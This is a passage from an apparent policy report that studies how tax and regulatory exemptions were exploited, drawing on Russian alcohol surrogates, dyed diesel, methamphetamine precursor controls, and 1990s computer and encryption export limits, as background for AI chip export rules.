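Surrogates such as tinctures and colognes were strong as well as cheap. Vodka is about 40% ethanol, while tinctures were often stronger and some colognes were more than 90%. Comparing prices by volume of liquid therefore understates their appeal. In an invented example, a 500 ml bottle of vodka costs 100 roubles and contains 200 ml of ethanol, while a 100 ml bottle of cologne costs 20 roubles and contains 90 ml. Each 100 ml of ethanol costs 50 roubles in the vodka and about 22 in the cologne. *Unrecorded alcohol consumption in Russia*, a 2011 study, found that surrogates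 were cheaper than vodka per unit of ethanol.

#### The Izhevsk study

The best-known evidence on how these products affected people comes from Izhevsk, an industrial city near the Urals. *Hazardous alcohol drinking and premature mortality in Russia* (Leon et al., 2007) is a case-control study of how men aged 25 to 54 who died in the city between October 2003 and October 2005 had lived. It compared them with living men of similar ages, drawn at random from the population register. Interviewers questioned someone who had lived with each man, and used the same method for the living men to keep the comparison fair. They obtained complete answers on about 1,500 men in each group.

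Among the dead, 51% had been hazardous drinkers, meaning that they had drunk non-beverage alcohol, shown signs of problem drinking, or both. Among the living it was 13%. Studies of this kind express the difference as an odds ratio:

(51 / 49) ÷ (13 / 87) ≈ 7

The odds of having been a hazardous drinker were about seven times as high among the dead as among the living. The odds ratio was 6.0 after the researchers adjusted for smoking and education. For non-beverage alcohol alone, it was 9.2 after they adjusted for age, and 7.0 after they also adjusted for education, smoking and how much ordinary alcohol the men drank.

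If the whole association were causal, hazardous drinking would explain a little over 42% of all the deaths. With a ratio of 6.0, five in every six deaths among hazardous drinkers would be extra deaths, and those men made up 51% of the dead. The study's own figure is 43%. This share includes problem drinkers who never drank cologne, so it is far too large as an estimate of the share of deaths caused by untaxed products.

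There are also good reasons for caution about the odds ratios. A widow who believes that drink killed her husband may remember his drinking differently from a woman whose husband is still alive. Men who drink aftershave also tend to have other problems that could raise their risk of dying. *Alcohol, drinking pattern and all-cause, cardiovascular and alcohol-related mortality in Eastern Europe* lists social isolation, unemployment, material deprivation and depression. That study avoided the memory problem by following people forward in time, but only seven participants said they drank surrogates when asked at a later examination. People who drink surrogates seldom join long-running health studies.

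In *Hazardous Alcohol Consumption Is a Major Factor in Male Premature Mortality*, Tomkins, Collier and colleagues (2012) returned to Izhevsk to address the doubts about memory. They recruited 2,000 men aged 25 to 54 and recorded who died between 2003 and 2009. They again concluded that hazardous drinking was a major cause of early death, so faulty recollection is unlikely to be the main explanation for the first result.

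The Izhevsk figures show that men who drank these liquids died at a very high rate, but not how many of them would have drunk vodka, home-made spirits or nothing if cologne had carried the same duty. They help estimate h, the relative harm of the exempt product, but hardly help estimate E, the extra use that the exemption caused. Even the estimate of h is imperfect, because the researchers adjusted for the ethanol in vodka and beer but not in the cologne, so some of the excess risk may come simply from drinking more alcohol.

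#### After the 2006 rules

In 2005 and 2006 the Russian government restricted the sale of non-beverage alcohol products as part of measures against unrecorded alcohol, which includes home-made and smuggled spirits as well as surrogates. Gil, Polikina and colleagues (2008) found in *Availability and characteristics of nonbeverage alcohols sold in 17 Russian cities* that these products were still widely available in 2007. According to ATTC Network's *Hazardous Alternatives to Alcohol Beverages are Still Widely Available in Russia*, the researchers judged that the restrictions were effective but did not go far enough.

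The longer-term figures look encouraging. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Alcohol Policy Impact Case Study* (2019) reports that unrecorded drinking fell by 48% between 2003 and 2016, and that deaths from alcohol poisoning fell by 73% among men and 78% among women between 2003 and 2017. It attributes these declines to a series of government policies, beginning with those against unrecorded alcohol.

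It is much less clear how much of this is due to the rules on surrogates. The decline began in 2003, before the rules existed. Recorded, taxed drinking also fell by 40% over the same years, so unrecorded alcohol's share of the total shrank by only about a tenth. The estimates also disagree. *Unrecorded alcohol consumption in Russia* puts total consumption at 15.7 litres of pure alcohol per adult in 2005 and 16.2 litres in 2008, which is a slight rise. Russian researchers have traditionally inferred unrecorded drinking from alcohol poisonings and alcoholic psychosis, so a drop in poisonings is not fully independent evidence that unrecorded drinking fell.

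*Consumption of Noncommercial Alcohol among Alcohol-Dependent Patients* reports that about 11,000 people in 22 Russian regions came to hospital with surrogate poisoning in the second half of 2006. The timing suggests that the new rules may have driven drinkers from cologne to something worse, but the paper does not establish this, and a bad batch of industrial liquid could produce the same pattern. Such a switch is still a real danger in principle. *Unrecorded alcohol consumption in Russia* describes people drinking disinfectants and alcohol containing toxic denaturants, which manufacturers add to make it unfit to drink. For someone who drinks it anyway, the additive makes the untaxed product more harmful than vodka, so h rises above 1.

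### Heating fuel on American roads

Diesel engines can run on heating oil. The United States taxes diesel used on roads but not chemically similar fuel used for heating. In a 2000 federal appeals court ruling, Judge Jacobs called this the "disparate taxation of interchangeable substances". A distributor could buy fuel tax-free, say it was for heating, and sell it to truckers.

Diesel tax evasion was plainly a crime, unlike selling rolling tobacco as pipe tobacco. The Federal Highway Administration reports that two people from Beverly Hills used fraudulent documents to buy more than 10 million gallons tax-free between March and June 1992. They pleaded guilty to felony tax evasion and agreed to repay nearly $2 million, or a little under 20 cents a gallon. The agency estimated that evaders avoided the tax on 15% to 25% of taxable gallons.

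Inspectors had to rely mostly on paperwork because taxed and untaxed diesel looked the same. In October 1993 the federal government began requiring untaxed diesel to be dyed red at the point of distribution. After that, an inspector could detect the offence from the colour of a fuel sample drawn from a truck.

Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, used the introduction of the dye to measure tax evasion. They reasoned that the dye would not change honest households' need for heating or honest truckers' need for diesel. If sales of taxed diesel jumped when the dye was introduced, and sales of heating oil fell by a matching amount, the difference must have been fuel that people had been using illegally.

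After the dye was introduced, taxed diesel sales rose by 26% and heating oil sales fell by a similar amount. Growth in road freight could explain the rise in diesel sales but is unlikely to explain the fall in heating oil sales. The effect was also larger in states with higher tax rates, where evaders had more to gain. It was larger, too, in states where audits were likely to be costly, and where evaders had therefore probably faced less risk of being caught before the dye.

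Marion and Muehlegger also found that heating oil sales responded less to cold weather before 1993 than they did once the dye was in use. This suggests that some of the oil had been going into trucks, which don't need more of it when it is cold. If 30 of every 100 gallons sold as heating oil went into trucks, a cold spell that raised the need for heating by 10% would raise sales by only 7%.

Their 26% fits the Highway Administration's estimate rather well. If evaders had been avoiding tax on a fifth of all road diesel, only 80 gallons in every 100 would have been taxed, and taxing the other 20 would have raised taxed sales by 25%. The Treasury's accounts suggest a smaller gain. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1996) reports that diesel tax collections rose by $1.2 billion in 1994, or 22.5%, leaving aside an increase in the tax rate. After allowing for refunds and economic growth, the Treasury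 attributed at most $700 million of the increase to better compliance, which amounts to a rise in collections of about 13%. Refunds probably account for part of the difference. Some users entitled to untaxed fuel may have bought taxed fuel and claimed refunds, in which case the rise in taxed sales would overstate the drop in illegal use. Still, *Revenue Impact of Diesel Fuel Dyeing* shows that the Treasury raised its forecast of diesel revenue for 1994 to 1998 by $5 billion, to $27.3 billion, based on the first results.

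Some evaders adapted. The dye marked untaxed diesel but not kerosene or jet fuel, which can be used in place of diesel. The working-paper version of the study, Marion and Muehlegger (2007), reports that sales of both fuels rose after the dye was introduced. The published article adds that the way sales responded to prices and taxes over time is consistent with the emergence of new evasion techniques. The rise in kerosene and jet fuel sales was evidently too small to cancel the gain in taxed diesel, though sales totals don't show how much of the extra kerosene and jet fuel was used in trucks.

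Evasion also reduced the revenue from tax increases, because a higher tax made evasion more profitable. Marion and Muehlegger estimated that, before the dye was introduced, a 10% increase in the tax rate raised revenue by only 6%, and that it would have raised revenue by 8.5% without evasion.

### Label, declared purpose and later use

American tobacco companies changed a label, or a cigar's weight by a fraction of a gram. Russian drinkers bought a product declared for one purpose and used it for another, and the gap existed because the duty depended on the declared purpose. With diesel, the declared purpose was often genuine for the fuel as a whole, but particular distributors or truckers broke the law by what they did with it after the sale.

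Relabelling tobacco as pipe tobacco was mostly lawful avoidance, although some companies complained to the Treasury that competitors were misclassifying their products. People who drank cologne were not evading tax, since none was due on it. Only the diesel trade depended on lawbreaking, and that seems to have limited it. Pipe tobacco rose from about 11% of all loose smoking tobacco sold in the United States in January 2009 to over 90% by September 2011. By contrast, before the dye was introduced, evaders avoided tax on perhaps a fifth of road diesel, even though heating oil was a perfect substitute that any diesel truck could burn.

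Under the switching condition, D + S + pF < A, a smoker who rolled cigarettes with pipe tobacco gave up almost nothing and ran no risk, so a saving of $9 a carton was enough to make nearly the whole market switch. A trucker who used untaxed diesel also lost nothing in quality but risked a penalty, pF, and the dye sharply raised the chance of being caught, p, without changing the tax or the fuel. Cologne differs because D is so large for most people that they would not drink it at any price. Those who did drink it were disproportionately poor, isolated or dependent on alcohol, so the exemption drew in the people the substitute was most likely to harm.

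The cases also differ in whether avoiding the tax did harm beyond the lost revenue. Untaxed diesel cost the government money, but a truck does much the same damage to roads and air whether or not its owner has paid the tax. The switch to pipe tobacco both reduced revenue and weakened the tax's effect on smoking. In Russia, the lost duty mattered less than the danger to drinkers, because the untaxed liquid could be stronger than vodka and was sometimes poisonous.

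Among the AI rules, the exemption for commercial recommender systems is most like the tax exemption for heating oil, because both depend on how the buyer uses the product after the sale. The comparison is imperfect, partly because fuel burns once and a chip runs for years. But a regulator that relies on the buyer's declaration is in roughly the same position as the American tax authorities before October 1993, when they could check paperwork but had no dye in the fuel to show that it was untaxed.

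## Evidence from controls on methamphetamine ingredients

The United States controls the ingredients of methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant, to stop people from making it. Most illegal laboratories have started from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also active ingredients in asthma and cold medicines. Producing these chemicals takes large industrial plants, so their supply is fairly concentrated, like that of AI chips. Congress did not want to take cold medicine off the shelves, so it exempted the forms and quantities that seemed least useful to criminals.

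### One exemption after another

A 1988 law, in force from 1989, made sellers of bulk powders used to make methamphetamine keep records and report to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), but it exempted finished medicines and chemical mixtures. According to DEA's *Removal of Thresholds for the List I Chemicals Pseudoephedrine and Phenylpropanolamine* (2010), traffickers moved to tablets in which ephedrine was the only active ingredient. They had earlier turned to ephedrine itself after DEA restricted another ingredient in 1980.

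Turning tablets into methamphetamine was still illegal under the exemption. The exemption helped traffickers because sellers' records included buyers of powder but not buyers of tablets. In the switching condition, buying the exempt product lowered p, the chance of detection.

Congress ended the exemption for single-ingredient ephedrine in 1993, and record-keeping rules began to apply to the tablets in April 1994. DEA's *Combination Ephedrine and Pseudoephedrine Drug Products Are Being Seized* reports a "dramatic change" shortly afterwards in what laboratories used, with a switch to pseudoephedrine and to tablets that combined ephedrine with another drug. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Drug Makers Buying Up Sinus Pills From Stores* describes a family with three shops in southern California that sold about 82,000 pounds of pseudoephedrine between August 1994 and June 1995.

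A second active ingredient in a medicine was evidently no great obstacle to methamphetamine laboratories, although many people in the industry believed it made the medicine less attractive to them. DEA found traces of such ingredients in 760 of the 1,343 methamphetamine samples it analysed in depth from 2005 to 2007. The samples were not necessarily representative.

A 1996 law extended controls to combination ephedrine products that October and to pseudoephedrine a year later, but kept easier terms for ordinary shoppers. The general threshold for a retail sale was 24 grams. Sales of ordinary packs, which held at most 3 grams, usually in blister packaging, did not count as regulated transactions.

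Companies asked for wider exemptions, and one argued that illegal laboratories had no interest in packs of two pills. DEA's *Implementation of the Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996* (2002) accepts that this might be true in shops, but not at the wholesale level, where orders were much larger. DEA also refused to waive registration for distributors that bought less than a monthly threshold, because anyone could then have obtained 2 pounds of pseudoephedrine a month without a background check. Yet it dropped its own plan to make shops keep combination ephedrine behind the counter, even though it warned that tighter wholesale controls would increase pressure on retail sources.

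The warning proved correct. A law passed in 2000 cut the retail threshold to 9 grams but again exempted blister packs. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, say that each federal law up to then had pushed producers towards whatever was still unregulated, and that many laboratories came to rely on medicines from ordinary shops.

States began restricting sales of medicines containing pseudoephedrine in 2004, and the federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, enacted in 2006, did so nationwide. It limited each customer to 3.6 grams per day and required sellers to store the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification and keep a logbook (Giommoni, *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*, 2024). Some laboratories then recruited groups of people who each bought a legal amount.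 GAO thought this partly explained why laboratory incidents had begun to rise again after a steep fall, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *GAO study and consumer polls find conflicting results in limiting pseudoephedrine access* (2013).

### The last two thresholds

The exemption for mixtures lasted longer. In 1998 DEA proposed restricting it to products with no more than 2% ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Makers of dietary supplements objected, and DEA's *Exemption of Chemical Mixtures* (2003) set the limit at 5%, a level at which DEA thought traffickers were unlikely to use the products.

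A year later the Food and Drug Administration banned the supplements, which should have removed most of the lawful demand. Instead, DEA received more requests to import large shipments of plant extract containing less than 5%. Such extract had always contained 6 to 8%, according to DEA's *Elimination of Exemptions for Chemical Mixtures* (2007). It looks very much as though suppliers had weakened their product to fit the exemption, just as arrow makers shortened their shafts to 17.9 inches.

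DEA suspected that the extract was going to methamphetamine laboratories but didn't establish why importers wanted it. It had documented extract or similar plant material at only 20 laboratories between 1998 and 2005, whereas American authorities seized 10,022 methamphetamine laboratories in 2004 alone. Even allowing for cases that investigators missed, the extract was probably a minor source of ingredients. DEA ended the exemption in 2007 mainly because it expected traffickers to use it more as their other sources closed, and because it could not enforce the new import quotas if some imports remained exempt.

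The wholesale quantity thresholds remained. Sellers had to report pseudoephedrine transactions only if a customer's purchases reached 1 kilogram in a month, so a buyer could get about 25 pounds a year from one supplier without being reported. DEA removed the threshold in 2010. It gave no example of a trafficker exploiting the threshold this way, but evidence would have been hard to find because sellers did not have to keep records of transactions below it.

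Hardly any lawful business needed the threshold. DEA believed that most, if not all, legitimate wholesale transactions were already above it, and estimated that removing it would add 55 hours of import and export paperwork a year nationwide. This gap was among the last to be closed, even though closing it placed very little burden on lawful business.

### Hospital admissions after each rule

In the best-known study of these laws, Cunningham and Liu (2003) analyzed methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California, Arizona and Nevada. Their statistical model estimates how much average admissions shifted after a rule took effect, allowing for existing trends and seasonal patterns. Reuter and Caulkins (2003) later described the results in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, as did Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025) in *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit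 drug markets?*, a review of 26 studies.

| Rule, and date used in the study | What it newly covered | Change in hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 law (1989) | Bulk powder | California: down 35% |
| 1993 law (August 1995) | Single-ingredient ephedrine tablets | California: down 48%; Arizona: down 71%; Nevada: down 52% |
| 1996 law, first stage (October 1996) | Combination ephedrine products | No significant change |
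| 1996 law, second stage (October 1997) | Pseudoephedrine products | Down 38% to 61% (Reuter and Caulkins), or 25% to 77% (Giommoni and colleagues) |

These large effects faded. Reuter and Caulkins say they had almost disappeared within 6 to 24 months. Giommoni and colleagues report that admissions were still below their old level eight years after the 1997 rule, but that cannot be right, because a study published in 2003 could not have covered eight years after 1997.

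The 1989 result is the weakest. Reuter and Caulkins point out that emergency-department cases involving other illegal drugs also fell by 25% at about that time, after the American and Colombian governments launched a crackdown on cocaine. Cunningham and Liu had no comparison series to separate the effect of the ingredient controls from that of the crackdown. Their later work on arrests in California did include a comparison with other drugs. Methamphetamine arrests fell by 51% after the 1995 rule and 60% after the 1997 rule, while arrests for marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not change, so a general shift in policing or drug use is unlikely to explain the declines.

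Other measures agree less well. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees testing positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. But San Diego was the only one of the five cities with the highest rates to see a decline after the 1997 rule. National figures for new users did not fall after any of the rules.

### The 1995 supply disruption

The sharpest change came in mid-1995, when the government disrupted the supply of ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Methamphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use of the drug among people under arrest by 55%. Felony arrests for methamphetamine halved, but they found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

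The price was back to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within eighteen months. If a 50% drop in admissions shrank steadily to zero over eighteen months, it would prevent as many admissions as normally occur in four and a half months. That is a real benefit, but much smaller than one might expect from the 50% figure.

It is also unclear which policy caused the fall. Giommoni and colleagues describe the disruption as the closure of a company that was diverting chemicals to laboratories, and count it as a separate success from the 1993 law. But the law's August 1995 regulation came at nearly the same time, so the two sets of studies may be measuring much the same fall and attributing it to different causes. A third possible cause is that DEA and foreign officials blocked or seized an estimated 200 tons of ephedrine bound for drug cartels over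 18 months ending in 1995, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. Closing the exemption for tablets may have contributed little by itself, particularly as laboratories had already begun switching to pseudoephedrine in 1994.

### Fewer laboratories, same consumption

The retail restrictions offer a cleaner test, because 35 states introduced them at different times between 2004 and 2006. Dobkin and colleagues compared changes in states that had adopted them with changes in states that had not yet done so. The laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36%, but they reduced output by only about 25% because they affected small laboratories most.

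Consumption did not measurably change. The researchers found no significant difference in positive drug tests among employees or hospital patients, no rise in purity-adjusted prices, and no change in arrests. They concluded that users were getting methamphetamine from outside their state, which fits the DEA's evidence that imports from Mexico rose at about that time.

If imports replaced all the lost output, E equals R in the earlier formula and net prevention is 1 − h. An imported gram causes as much addiction as a local one, so h is 1 for that harm and the laws prevented no addiction. But imports leave little toxic laboratory waste in American communities, so h is close to 0 for that harm and the laws prevented nearly all the waste that the lost output would have produced. For this reason, Dobkin and colleagues call the fall in production a policy success in itself.

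Mexico then tightened its own rules. It limited pseudoephedrine imports from November 2005, acted against a major illegal importer in March 2007 and banned nearly all uses of the chemical in July 2008. After the action against the importer, methamphetamine treatment admissions fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, according to Giommoni and colleagues. The ban had a much smaller effect. Admissions fell by 15% in Mexico and did not fall in Texas. The number of laboratories seized in the United States rose from 3,097 in 2007 to 3,924 in 2008, so some production may have moved back there.

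The Mexican controls did not work for long either. Reason's *Congress Restricted Access to Allergy Pills* cites a later federal drug assessment that found Mexican cartels, by then the main suppliers, easily evaded the import restrictions. Methamphetamine in the United States had reached its highest purity and lowest price since 2005.

### Futile, or a way to buy time?

Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the whole effort "a game of Whack-a-Mole" in which production simply moved to Mexico. The long-run record gives this view considerable support. But production in Mexico did not depend on any American exemption. Traffickers moved there partly because the exemptions were closing, and a 1988 law with no exemptions would have faced the same problem, perhaps sooner.

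The exemptions weakened the controls during the 1990s, and closing them had some effect when it cut off a source that large producers were using. The first stage of the 1996 law failed, probably because large producers made little use of the products it covered. Across all the drugs and countries in their review, Giommoni and colleagues classed as effective 5 of 10 wholesale rules, 7 of 25 retail rules, and both actions against individual companies. These counts are crude, since a rule could qualify even if its effect was brief, but they suggest that regulators gain more by acting where large quantities are traded.

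Closing gaps in the rules helped for a while, but not for long compared with how long the next gap stayed open. About four and a half years passed before the rules covered ephedrine tablets, another three and a half before they covered pseudoephedrine, and more than eight more before federal law seriously restricted sales of ordinary packs. If each of the three rules that reduced admissions worked for 6 to 24 months, the controls had a noticeable effect for between one and a half and six of the roughly sixteen years from 1989 to 2006. Some effects lasted longer. For example, voluntary treatment admissions in California stayed lower for four years after the 1997 rule.

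There is less evidence that the closures permanently raised traffickers' costs. Reuter and Caulkins found in their review that methamphetamine prices were in long-term decline, with only brief interruptions. They also warned that the rules may burden manufacturers, shops and patients long after the benefit has faded, so a rule that looks worthwhile in its first year may not be worthwhile over ten.

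A case from the cocaine trade is more encouraging. In the early 2000s, the United States began producing and exporting far more of an unregulated chemical that could directly replace a controlled one used to make cocaine. The government regulated the substitute in 2006. Giommoni and colleagues report that the share of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year then fell by 32%, with little or no recovery during eight years of follow-up. This is a surprisingly large effect for one rule on one chemical, and other changes in cocaine supply may explain part of it. But if the rule caused even half of the drop, closing an exemption can have a lasting effect when traffickers have no other good substitute ready.

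## Evidence from export limits on computers and encryption

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a set speed and encryption software with secret keys above a set length. Both limits lost most of their force within about a decade, but the encryption limit left weaknesses in ordinary software that lasted longer than the limit itself.

### Speed limits for computers

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how personal computers made that impossible, because factories around the world were making millions of small machines that nobody could track. The Commerce Department lifted controls on the first of them in January 1985. After that it needed a way to tell an ordinary computer from a supercomputer.

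Export limits on computers came to use a score measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP in current AI chip limits, the score combined the rate of operations with the length of the numbers involved. The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006). In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers, described in GAO's *Export Controls* (2000).

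| Tier | Countries | Exports that needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | None |
| 2 | Countries in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; from 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers |
| 4 | Countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya | Essentially prohibited |

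The separate thresholds in tier 3 in effect exempted civilian buyers of machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. Exporters had to determine for themselves whether a buyer was civilian, which was especially hard in China, where many state companies had close ties to the army. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) reports that 77 high-performance computers went to China without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997, and that 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to export violations in July 1998 and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

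Inspections were of limited use. An inspector could confirm that a computer was where the exporter had sent it, but officials at American weapons laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide what the computer was doing. China allowed no such visits until 1998. In 1997 Congress required exporters to give ten days' notice of any sale to a tier 3 country above 2,000 MTOPS, so that the government could object. In August 2000 the government stopped distinguishing between civilian and military buyers and set a single tier 3 threshold of 28,000 MTOPS.

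### Faster processors and linked machines

For civilian buyers in tier 3, the threshold rose from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in 1999, 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The 2002 threshold was almost a thousand times the 1992 threshold, so it roughly doubled every year on average.

Officials mostly set the thresholds to follow the market. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected a computer with eight processors and a score of 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001. The new threshold of 28,000 was just above that score. The 2002 threshold matched the score of a popular server with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors. By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rules many of them would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in China.

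A buyer could also start with a slower computer and add processors later. In 1994 Silicon Graphics, a workstation maker, sold one model with 2 processors for $128,000 and with 18 for $1.2 million. An entry-level machine of this kind fell below the threshold, and its owner could upgrade it without the manufacturer knowing. This resembles splitting a large order into small ones. When GAO asked in 1998, however, government agencies produced no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer. That is only mildly reassuring, because an added circuit board would be hard to detect from outside the building.

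Clusters were a bigger problem. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that share a task over a network, and none of its parts needed a licence. By May 1999, engineers had used readily available components to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold that the government set for tier 3 more than a year later. GAO concluded in December 2000 that the export control system was ineffective because it covered individual machines and could not control clusters.

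A cluster usually performed worse than a single supercomputer with the same score. Goodman and colleagues reported in 1995 that the networks in clusters were typically 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and badly on weather prediction, where processors constantly exchange results. Officials at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. The loss of quality (D) and the cost of switching (S) in the switching condition were therefore substantial for some military work, though both were shrinking.

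### Which computers the government could still control

The Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned the study by Goodman and colleagues to find a workable threshold. The researchers looked for a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the most powerful computer that exporters and officials could not realistically keep track of. A model was harder to track if it was small, cheap, easy to upgrade, sold through dealers or sold in large numbers. The researchers judged that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, once a second-hand market had formed.

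On that basis, the floor was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. The study projected that it would rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

Military uses set the ceiling, because a threshold was worth having only if it kept some important task out of reach. The study found one group of such tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS and another, including military weather forecasting, at about 10,000. The usable band between the floor and the first group was therefore narrow, and it would close within about two years. Most military work could already be done on computers below the floor. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

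The study also found no natural gap in performance among commercial computers where the government could set a threshold. Wherever the government set it, someone could take a computer just below the threshold and exceed it by adding a few processors.

In 1998, GAO criticized the study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and no estimate of what controlling them would cost. GAO's own inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Three Japanese companies were the only global competitors to American manufacturers, and Japan had similar controls. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers when, according to the study they relied on, machines twice as fast were uncontrollable.

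The two assessments conflict less than they appear to because they addressed different questions. GAO asked whether a foreign manufacturer could replace the American one, while Goodman and colleagues asked whether American machines would reach restricted buyers once dealers had sold thousands of them. A buyer needs only one of these routes. GAO's criticism of the study's evidence was justified, but the study's forecast proved fairly accurate, and GAO's verdict two years later was harsher than anything in the study.

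### Whether the computer limits delayed anyone

The best evidence for the limits comes from the Cold War. Goodman and colleagues knew of few instances in which a hostile country had covertly obtained and used a Western supercomputer. The most powerful computer that the Soviet Union put into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, performed 94 million floating-point operations per second. The American Cray-1, designed in the 1970s, had a theoretical peak of 160 million. Soviet industry had many other problems, so export controls can't explain the whole gap.

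The gap remained in 1998. American officials believed that China's best confirmed machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000. Observers estimated that Russia was 3 to 10 years behind the West.

The thresholds give a rough idea of how long a lawful buyer might have waited for a fast computer. A Cray C90 with 16 processors, among the fastest computers installed in 1995, scored 21,125 MTOPS. A civilian buyer in China could not import a computer that fast without a licence until August 2000, five years later. The real delay was probably shorter for many uses, because clusters had passed that score by 1999 and a buyer could apply for a licence.

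In India, by contrast, export controls encouraged a new supplier. The country's weather bureau installed a Cray supercomputer in 1986, but the conditions of the sale barred other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, tired of the cost and the restrictions, built their own computers, called Param, from Western chips that anyone could buy. By the mid-1990s they had installed more than 30 in India and abroad, including some in Russia, though the machines were still well behind the best American ones.

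The value of a delay also depended on what the computer was for. According to a 1998 Energy Department study described by GAO, faster computers would have helped China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. A country building a simple first bomb could manage with personal computers. The limits probably slowed some advanced work into the 1990s, but by 2000 they could have delayed only those who needed a tightly integrated machine.

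### The measure that replaced MTOPS

MTOPS had become a poor measure as well as a low threshold. It counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had gained for handling sound and video, and so could overstate their scientific capability by as much as a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with adjusted peak performance. The new score counts floating-point operations on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second, and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and by 0.3 for all others. (A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers.)

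The new threshold was 0.75. A vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and any other computer at 2.5 trillion, because the weights counted an operation on a non-vector computer as a third as useful as one on a vector computer. The measure itself therefore included a rough allowance for h, the relative harm of the substitute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. The formula targeted specialised machines more precisely, but the threshold still became outdated. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016) records a later increase.

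### The 40-bit limit on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million keys a second would try them all in about 13 days, and a hundred such computers would need about three hours. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many as a 40-bit key, so trying them all is infeasible.

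In the early 1990s the United States still treated strong encryption as a munition. From 1992 it exempted mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, which companies could export after a quick review. Software firms therefore produced two editions. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. The two editions were otherwise nearly identical. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took about eight days to break a message encrypted with the export edition, mostly using idle workstations.

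Another exemption covered print. Exporting an encryption program on a disk required a licence, but exporting the same program in a book did not. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of code for PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and turned them back into working software. This was lawful avoidance, and it required little more than tedious proofreading.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most of its limits on encryption exports. Companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. Publishers of freely available source code only had to notify the government. This exemption somewhat resembles the one for published weights in the January 2025 model-weight control.

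The encryption limit worked best on people who were not trying to get round it. It almost certainly delayed ordinary people's use of strong encryption. Most kept whatever their browser came with, so many people outside the United States had weak protection for several years. Intelligence agencies presumably found their messages easier to read, though the public record does not show how useful this was. The limit was much less likely to have delayed criminals or foreign governments, because PGP had been circulating abroad since 1991, companies outside the United States sold strong encryption of their own, and foreign buyers faced no American penalty for using either.

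### Export-grade settings in 2015

Support for the weak encryption also outlasted the rule. Web servers had to communicate with both editions of a browser, so their software supported both export-grade and strong settings. Much of it still supported the export-grade settings in 2015. That year, researchers showed that an attacker who could interfere with a connection could sometimes make a modern browser and server use the old settings, and then break the short keys. This put Americans at risk too, although the export limit was never meant to weaken their encryption.

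Progress in computing undermined both limits. Faster processors made the exempt computers more capable, so buyers had less and less need for the controlled ones. Faster processors also made exempt encryption easier to break, so it became more dangerous to its users each year. The earlier formula for net prevention would leave out this harm to users. It counts only the harm that moves to an exempt product when people switch to get round a rule, and most users of export-grade encryption were not trying to get round one.

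## AI chips designed to fall below export limits

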